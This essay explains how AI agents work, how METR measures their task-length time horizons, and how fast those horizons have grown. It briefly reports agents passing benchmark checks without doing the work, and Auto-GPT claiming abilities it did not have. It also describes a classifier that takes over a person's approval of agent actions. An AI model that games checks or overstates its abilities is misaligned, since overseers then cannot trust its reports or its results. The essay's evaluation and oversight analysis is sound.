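# How fast AI agents are improving, and how reliable they must be to work unsupervised

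## What agents are, and why being able to do a task differs from doing it reliably

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Besides writing text, an agent can search the web, edit files, run programs, send messages or buy things, and it chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. Programmers give agents a lot of their work. Other people use them to compile research reports, deal with customers, or operate a desktop computer through a virtual keyboard and mouse.

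People have never agreed on what the word "agent" covers. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two current definitions. OpenAI focuses on what the user gets, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition is about how the system works, with the language model itself directing the process and deciding which tools to use. The programmer Simon Willison once gathered 211 definitions from people on Twitter and avoided the term for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he settled on a short one, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Its advantage is that one can follow it step by step.

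### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks for a morning flight from Chicago to Portland on 3 March, for under $300. The agent has tools to read the user's calendar, search for flights, book a flight and send an email. An ordinary program, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, connects the model to these tools. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of each tool. The model can't access the airline's website directly, so it outputs a request for the harness to search for flights from Chicago to Portland on 3 March.

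The harness runs the search, adds the list of flights to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. The model picks a flight at $240 and requests a booking. The airline's site returns an error because someone else has just taken the last seat at that fare. The harness adds the error to the text and sends it back to the model. The model picks the next flight, at $265, and this time the site returns a confirmation number. The model then writes a closing message to the user with no tool request, which ends the loop.

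An agent has few other parts. The growing record of earlier steps serves as its short-term memory, as Willison points out, and developers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, in case the model never finishes. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which programmers fix the order of the steps in advance and the model only carries out each one. A workflow is more predictable, while an agent can cope with unplanned events such as the sold-out fare. However, an agent costs more to run, and one error can lead to another.

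"Portland" in the example could mean the city in Oregon or the one in Maine, and both have airports. If the model searches for the wrong one in the first round, every later step can still succeed. The search returns real flights, the booking goes through, and the agent reports the task as done. The loop gives an agent good feedback on whether an action worked, but much poorer feedback on whether it was the right action. Checking the calendar or asking the user would have settled which Portland was meant, but the model has to choose to do so.

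### Benchmarks and success rates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. To turn the Portland booking into a benchmark task, a researcher would build a mock airline site and give the agent the request. When the agent finishes, a program would check the site's database for one reservation in the right name, to the right airport, on the right day and within budget. If the reservation is there, the run counts as a success.

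Real suites work in much the same way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes one in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. METR runs an agent six times on each task, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Staff then review any run in which the agent may have gained the score without doing the work. This review is necessary because automatic scoring can be wrong. Kapoor (2025), in *Building and evaluating AI Agents That Matter*, notes that the tests in two well-known coding benchmarks sometimes pass incorrect code.

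The success rate, the share of runs that succeed, is the number developers usually report, but it doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks six times and succeed in 50% of their runs. The first might solve five of the tasks every time and never solve the rest. The second might solve every task in three of its six runs. People who work with the first agent soon learn which tasks to give it, but they can't do this with the second, because any task may fail on any run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the field's reliance on average success for this reason, and adds that the average counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file as the same failure.

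### Capability and reliability

A booking agent that sends 90 of every 100 travellers to the right place can do the task, but not reliably. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, drew this distinction in August 2024 in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*. They wrote that such an agent would not succeed as a product.

A 90% success rate is excellent for a demonstration. An agent that books one trip in front of an audience will get it right nine times in ten, and the audience will rightly conclude that software can now do something new. But a consultant who uses the agent for twenty trips a year should expect about two wrong bookings. If the errors are independent, the chance of a year without any is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A company that books a thousand trips a month will have around a hundred bad bookings, and because it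 won't know which ones they are, somebody has to check all thousand. The agent may still be worth using. If a check takes one minute and a booking takes fifteen, it saves most of the labour, but the company still needs someone to check every booking.

Capability, then, is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Kapoor sets a very low bar, counting an agent as capable if it succeeds at least once in many attempts. An agent that books correctly only one time in ten has about an 88% chance of at least one correct booking in twenty tries. That is enough for some work. A mathematician can run an agent twenty times on a formal proof and keep an attempt that passes, because a computer can check each one. Booking has no such check to catch a ticket to the wrong Portland, and twenty attempts would produce twenty tickets.

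Reliability involves more than a high success rate. In *New Paper*, an essay from February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare it with what people mean by a reliable coworker: someone who gets the same thing right each time, copes when conditions are imperfect, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can fix. Admitting doubt matters a great deal in practice. Suppose the booking agent would still get ten trips in a hundred wrong on its own, but stops on those ten to ask which Portland the traveller means. A person then has to answer ten questions instead of checking a hundred bookings, so the agent is nearly as useful as a perfect one even though it is no better at finding flights.

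Rabanser and colleagues argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a less capable one can be very reliable within its range. For example, a twenty-line script that books the same Monday shuttle every week can do little else, but a company could leave it running unsupervised for years.

### Four degrees of supervision

How much unreliability people can tolerate in an agent depends on how closely someone supervises it. Engineers were grading levels of automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to Sheridan and Verplank, who defined ten levels for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses four levels and calls the highest "human-out-of-the-loop". For present-day agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy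 for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only monitor.

They mainly argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a less capable one work unsupervised on a simple, well-defined task. People are more tempted to leave better models unsupervised, but doing so is still a choice.

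Four degrees are enough for the questions that matter here:

1. A person approves each action. The booking agent proposes the search and waits, then proposes the purchase and waits again.
2. A person reviews the finished result. The agent does all the searching and choosing by itself, but it buys nothing until the user has read the itinerary.
3. A person hears about the task only when something looks wrong. The agent buys the ticket, and an automatic check raises an alarm if, say, the fare is over budget or the destination clashes with the calendar.
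4. Nobody looks. The agent buys the ticket and the traveller finds out at the airport.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has settings close to each of these. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent asks before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode lets it edit files without asking, and the programmer reviews the changes afterwards. In "auto" mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place and blocks those that look dangerous. A further mode skips nearly all the checks. Users can also set different permissions for different actions. In Anthropic's example, a user always lets the agent read a calendar but wants to approve any invitation it sends. A user can also approve a whole plan at the start instead of each step.

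The default has recently moved down this list. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on its main individual and team plans would start in auto mode, where the classifier replaces a person's approval. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Users can still switch back to approving each action themselves.

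People can supervise an agent's output more closely than its actions. Anthropic describes how Nuro, one of its customers, leaves research agents running overnight in auto mode and has finished code changes ready for review by morning. Nobody watches the agents work, but an engineer reads the code they produce. That review can catch bad code before it goes into use, but it can't stop an agent from deleting a file or sending a message overnight.

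Here, "unsupervised" means that a person is alerted only to apparent problems, or that nobody looks at all. Alerts are better than nothing, but in both cases the agent's work takes effect before anyone has approved the action or checked the result. A mistake that triggers no alert does as much harm as it would if there were no alerts. A booking for the wrong Portland, at a good price on the right day, could easily be such a mistake.

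### From the experiments of 2023 to the agents of late 2026

People tried running AI models without supervision almost as soon as the models seemed good enough. In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, two free programs, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, drew a great deal of attention online. Yohei Nakajima, who wrote BabyAGI, told Fortune (2023) that the idea began as a fully autonomous company run by GPT-4. Nakajima was mainly an investor, not a software developer, and the first version of BabyAGI wrote out steps but did not carry them out.

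Both programs called GPT-4 repeatedly, as Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) recounts. The first call gave the model a goal, such as a seven-day meal plan, and asked for a list of tasks; later calls took the tasks one at a time. GPT-4 usually wrote a sensible list and sometimes completed a task or two, but then it lost track of the plan. One early reviewer found that BabyAGI kept rewriting its first task and never reached the second. A tester for Tom's Hardware asked Auto-GPT for a company website and got generic copy with made-up details. The program could not ask follow-up questions and claimed abilities it did not have. By the end of the year most people had given up on both.

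Understanding AI attributes much of the trouble to training. GPT-4 had learned mainly by predicting the next word of existing documents. A small mistake early in a task put it in a situation those documents rarely covered, which made further mistakes more likely. During 2024, AI companies shifted a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The change showed up in products quite suddenly. Early in 2024, the software company StackBlitz tried to build a tool that would write a whole application from one request, but the models could not produce accurate code. It tried again with mid-2024 models and built Bolt.new, a commercial product. Coding agents for professional programmers followed, along with agents that operate a computer's screen and others that spend several minutes researching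 a question.

Agents have since improved faster than the tests used to measure them. METR tracks their progress with the time horizon, the length of task an agent is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, or two working days. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled professional a day or more.

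That record shows how fast capability has grown, but not whether reliability will follow. There is reason to expect it to, because failures become rarer as success rates rise. A booking agent whose success rate improves from 90% to 99% makes a tenth as many mistakes. But in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that progress would continue so smoothly, because the techniques that get a system to 90% are unlikely to get it to 100%. Reliability also needs to improve before people stop checking agents' work, and many have already begun to stop.

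## How the length of task an agent can finish is measured

An agent that scores 50% on one benchmark may be far better than an agent that scores 80% on another, if the first benchmark's tasks are harder. METR therefore rates every task on the same scale, the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced this method, which produced what is probably the best-known chart of AI progress.

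### From human times to a horizon

METR first pays people to do the tasks and times them. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the 2025 study, they made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR leaves failed attempts out of this calculation.

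One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four files, one of which is named "run.sh". Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes. Working out how to convert data from one format to another, using only example files, takes 56 minutes. A typical eight-hour task is to rewrite part of a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics chip.

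METR then runs each agent on every task several times, about eight in the 2025 study, and counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, such as the speed of a program, METR sets a pass mark at human level. For a group of eight-hour machine learning tasks, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR uses a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones:

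p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^k)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds at it. T50 is the 50% time horizon. When t equals T50, the fraction t/T50 is 1, so p is one half whatever k is. The exponent k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR writes the same curve using the logarithm of t, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. A computer finds the T50 and k that best match the agent's record of successes and failures, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

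To get the 80% horizon, one sets p to 0.8 and solves for t, which gives T80 = T50 × (1/4)^(1/k). If an agent has a T50 of two hours and a k of 1, its T80 is a quarter of two hours, or 30 minutes. A second agent with the same T50 but a k of 0.6 has a much flatter curve:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success, k = 1 | Predicted success, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 91% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 70% |
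| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 30% |

The second agent does better on long tasks and worse on short ones, and its 80% horizon is only 12 minutes. Both slopes are realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a k between about 0.8 and 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, so k was close to 0.6.

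### What the number means

AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, uses METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 as its example, a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that the agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly five hours, though many people would take it to mean that the agent can work alone for that long. According to METR, when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. An agent can also run for a long time without having a long horizon. BabyAGI could have kept rewriting its first task all night, but GPT-4, the model behind it, had a horizon of under four minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026.

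A 50% success rate could mean that an agent always solves half the tasks and never the other half, or that it solves each task half the time. Real agents fall in between. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives GPT-5 a new two-hour task doesn't know which of these groups the task belongs to.

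The time a task takes also depends on who is timed. METR's timed workers come to each task with little or no background, like a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this on a few real fixes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times. A fix that takes a maintainer ten minutes might therefore count as a task of 50 minutes to three hours, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

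### The task suites

The first suite had 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six were single steps of software work lasting from 1 to 30 seconds, which METR wrote to measure early models such as GPT-2. Another 97 came mostly from HCAST, a collection of software tasks lasting from one minute to 30 hours. The other seven were eight-hour machine learning tasks from a benchmark called RE-Bench. Some lengths had very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the first results, counted only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and argued that an AI company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests.

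In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring was faulty or agents could pass without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Some horizons changed a lot even though the models were the same. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the new figures were still within the old margins of error because those margins were so wide.

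METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Measuring those 26 would mean paying several engineers to work for a day or more on each task, and many of their attempts would produce no usable time. In the 2025 study, nearly half the human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks let METR measure stronger agents, but they also make the method rely more on guesswork. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal's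 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

It is also unclear how meaningful task length is for very long projects. METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. An hour of debugging is hard to split up because each step depends on the one before. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that a month-long software project is often easier to split, since several people can build different parts at once. Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that many such projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, an agent that could reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size, and a horizon of a year would mean little. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough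 might itself take two months.

### Why estimates above 16 hours became unreliable

To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the agent usually fails. The second suite no longer has enough. It has no task longer than 30 hours, and Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

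METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours, and the upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task. METR calculates such intervals by drawing many random samples from its tasks and runs and fitting the curve to each sample. If a sample leaves out a few of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the curve hardly falls within the range of the data and reaches 50% at a much longer task length. This problem is worse for stronger models. In May 2026, when METR posted its warning about figures above 16 hours, it could tell that the newest model was very capable but could not distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 60.

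### How much the result depends on the analysis

By then, METR had found that its own software was making every curve slightly too flat. The software used regularization, a penalty that stops a curve from following random noise too closely. For a strong agent, most of the data come from tasks shorter than its horizon, so a flatter curve through those points falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR corrected the error on 3 March 2026, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

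In a note later that month, METR tested its other assumptions. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and because the logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, a few of them flatten the whole fit. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Mistakes on easy tasks had therefore raised its published 50% horizon.

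The note also compared other curve shapes, and reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Removing the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, had an even larger effect. Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done very well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

The human times used to measure task length are also noisy. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimated times fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest probably look that way partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. METR considers the choice of tasks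 the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction.

A more basic assumption is that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in October in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They relied mainly on item-response theory, a statistical method used in many school exams to estimate each question's difficulty and each pupil's ability from the same set of answers. They used it to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared that difficulty with the human time. Difficulty rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,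 although both are tenfold gains.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves allow for the flat stretch. On tasks left out of the fit, these curves predicted success better than a straight-line version on all twelve measures they tried. Allowing for the flat stretch mostly changes the figures for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into minutes, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons after rescaling. METR's chart therefore seems to rank models well even where its labels in minutes are wrong. But nobody knows whether the straight line continues beyond 30 hours. There could be another flat stretch, which METR's original type of fit would not reveal.

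ErnestScribbler (2026) re-examined the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a late November post on the forum LessWrong. METR treats each time as exact and ignores failed attempts, but if half the people who try a task give up, the average time of those who finish is probably too low. Accounting for failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowers them. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person usually differs from another, horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

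The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every version. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, so the number of months between doublings stays the same. Only an error that changes with task length can distort the growth rate. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to better engineers, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this and has asked METR for it.

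### Tasks cleaner than real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and are scored automatically, while most jobs involve other people, shifting goals and results that no program can check. This is a reason to doubt that METR's chart is good evidence about jobs, though many readers take it that way. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart online with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

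METR itself describes the tasks as much cleaner than real work and rejects the idea that an agent with an eight-hour horizon could automate all jobs. It defends the trend with evidence from Kwa and colleagues, who rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. This evidence is useful but limited, because agents' work on even the messiest of these tasks could be scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be slower on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

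Although the method works well on software, human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian point out that when METR tried its method on questions about videos, the time people needed had little to do with whether the AI succeeded.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised would rather know the length of task at which it succeeds 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish this figure, and Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure even a 95% horizon. Measuring horizons at such high success rates would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. Even rare faults in the benchmark would also obscure the result, since a perfect agent would score 99% if the scoring program were broken on one task in a hundred.

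For the two agents in the table, which both have a 50% horizon of two hours, the formula still gives 99% horizons of 73 seconds and about 3 seconds. This twentyfold gap comes entirely from the slope, which METR found to be sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects the true 99% horizon to do the same, but it has no direct measurement to confirm this.

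## How fast capability has grown, and whether it is levelling off

The doubling time is much steadier than any single model's horizon, and it has shortened over the years. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues lowered the estimate to roughly 3.6 months, according to figures from The Information that Faisal reports.

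### From doubling times to growth per year

If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/d) in a year. Because d is in the exponent, modest differences between doubling times become large differences in growth:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
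| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

At the first of these rates, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours in two years, and at the rate for models since 2024, to about 300 hours. Yet METR's three January estimates all come from the same chart and differ mainly in where the trend line starts. Few models set a new record in any one year, so a line that starts later is fitted to fewer points. Even for the line from 2023, METR's interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which means the horizon grows by a factor of between 5 and 11 a year.

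The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2023, it was 165 days with the old suite and 131 days with the new one. The new suite lowered the horizons of the early GPT-4 models and raised those of recent models, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite better, but thinks its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is faster than January's estimate for models since 2023 but slower than its estimate for models since 2024. The fast trend therefore seems to have continued through 2026 without speeding up again. The November and January estimates used different tasks, so a three-week gap between them means little.

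METR's January estimates for individual models, together with the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra gives, show how wide the margins are:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
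| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals in neighbouring rows overlap so much that the table can't show whether Claude Opus 4.5 was better than GPT-5. Over three years, though, the growth is far larger than the uncertainty. Even if GPT-4's true horizon was at the top of its interval and Opus 4.6's was at the bottom, the horizon would still have grown 46-fold in 35 months, doubling about every six months.

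Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can finish even longer tasks, ones that take a person about a working week.

### A second measure, built without human times

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, tracks progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. Benjamin Todd's spring 2026 post *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes it as combining 37 benchmarks. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as Nguyen and Fithian did with METR's tasks. A simple average would not work, because older models fail the hard benchmarks and newer ones have little left to gain on the easy ones. The scores have no natural unit. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025,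 scores 154, with an interval from about 152 to 158.

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose 90% faster over the most recent two years of its data than over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. It also finds a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

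People can see a bend in a trend line where there isn't one, so Epoch AI also ran a more formal test. It fitted several curves, from a straight line to one that keeps getting steeper, to four measures of capability, then compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. If the horizon's doubling time were constant, its logarithm would rise in a straight line, so acceleration in the logarithm means the horizon has grown faster than exponentially.

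The agreement between the two measures is reassuring, but they share some weaknesses. Both rely on tasks that people can package and score, and AI companies train their models on similar tasks.

### Why many people expected a plateau

The first reason concerned pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For years, companies had improved their models mainly by using more text and computing power in this stage. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) summarized reports that larger pretraining runs were giving unsatisfying returns, or at least that companies found them hard to carry out. Most of these reports attributed the problem to a shortage of good text. Another possibility was that more pretraining would not help much even with enough good text. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which had the largest known pretraining runs at the time, did not seem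 much better than models trained with far less computing power.

Later data from OpenAI support the reports. The company has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026.

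Capability kept rising anyway, because companies had found that they could also raise it with reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in his essay *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from this later training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the essay, gives its figures. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the capability index, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

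The sceptics were largely right about pretraining, at least at OpenAI, but wrong to infer that capability would stall. Redwood Research had already noted in May 2025, as a reason for caution, that GPT-4.5 was substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects and had probably not been trained with effective reinforcement learning.

The next argument was that reinforcement learning would soon hit a limit of its own. It could grow quickly at first because it started from a very small share of the computing budget. A company that uses 99 units of computing power for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning can increase the reinforcement learning a hundredfold while only doubling the total. After that, the two are about equal, and reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget, which depends on chips, electricity and new data centres. On this view, the fast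 growth since 2024 was a one-time catch-up, and horizons would return to the older trend in 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research also thought reinforcement learning was probably slower and harder to scale up than pretraining, at least for a time.

In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looked back on arguments that progress that year might be very fast, with a horizon of eight hours by August. Horizons had in fact doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Greenblatt called this somewhat faster than before but not much faster. Companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, without a very large jump in capability.

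But the predicted slowdown has not come yet. Horizons were still doubling at the faster rate by November 2026, according to Faisal's report. METR says on its time-horizon page that it doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which would level off at a ceiling, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This means METR's chart could not show a ceiling until growth had begun to slow. The arithmetic behind the budget argument is still sound, and 2027 will test the argument better than 2026 did.

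### The gap between checkable work and judgment

A third argument, which has held up best, is that reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, as it can for code or mathematics, but is much harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to appear. A researcher who picks a new direction, for example, may not learn for a year whether it was a good one. Agents could therefore keep improving at tasks with checkable answers while improving little at much of the work people care about.

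METR's November update included open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and welcomed the attempt to measure their performance.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, makes a similar distinction in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls Astra a genuine advance that looks "pretty impressive", but expects it to do best in verifiable domains and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

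Benchmark designers, like the companies that train the models, need tasks that a program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this skews benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, and cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that time horizons on real work are far shorter and grow more slowly. *How to game the METR plot* adds that METR's chart measures exactly the skills that companies are training for, so it may be a poor guide to other skills.

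This is good evidence that capability is uneven, but weaker evidence that it has stopped growing anywhere. METR's results on judgment are a first measurement, and detecting a plateau takes more than one. Kwa and colleagues found that agents improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner software tasks, but that doesn't settle how fast agents are improving at work that a person has to judge.

### How saturation makes a rising trend look flat

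Progress sometimes seems to level off only because models are already near the maximum score on a benchmark. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a cybersecurity test called ExploitBench. Even a much better model could hardly score higher on these tests.

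METR's formula shows how the flattening begins well before 100%. Take five models, each with twice the horizon of the one before, and let k be 1. One benchmark has only 15-minute tasks and another only eight-hour tasks:

| 50% horizon | Score on 15-minute tasks | Score on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 11% |
| 2 hours | 89% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 94% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 97% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 98.5% | 67% |

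Across the five models, the gains on the short tasks shrink from nine points to one and a half, while the gains on the long tasks grow from nine points to about seventeen. Progress can therefore appear to be levelling off or speeding up, depending on the length of the tasks used to measure it.

The drop in failures from 20% to 1.5% is also hard to see in the flat part of the first column, but it matters to anyone who wants to rely on an agent.

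How the evaluator sets up a test can matter as much as the questions. The ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI-3, reported that Astra scored 63% on the benchmark with one harness and 99% with another, as Marcus notes. Whether the benchmark looks finished or still leaves plenty of room for progress therefore depends on which score is plotted.

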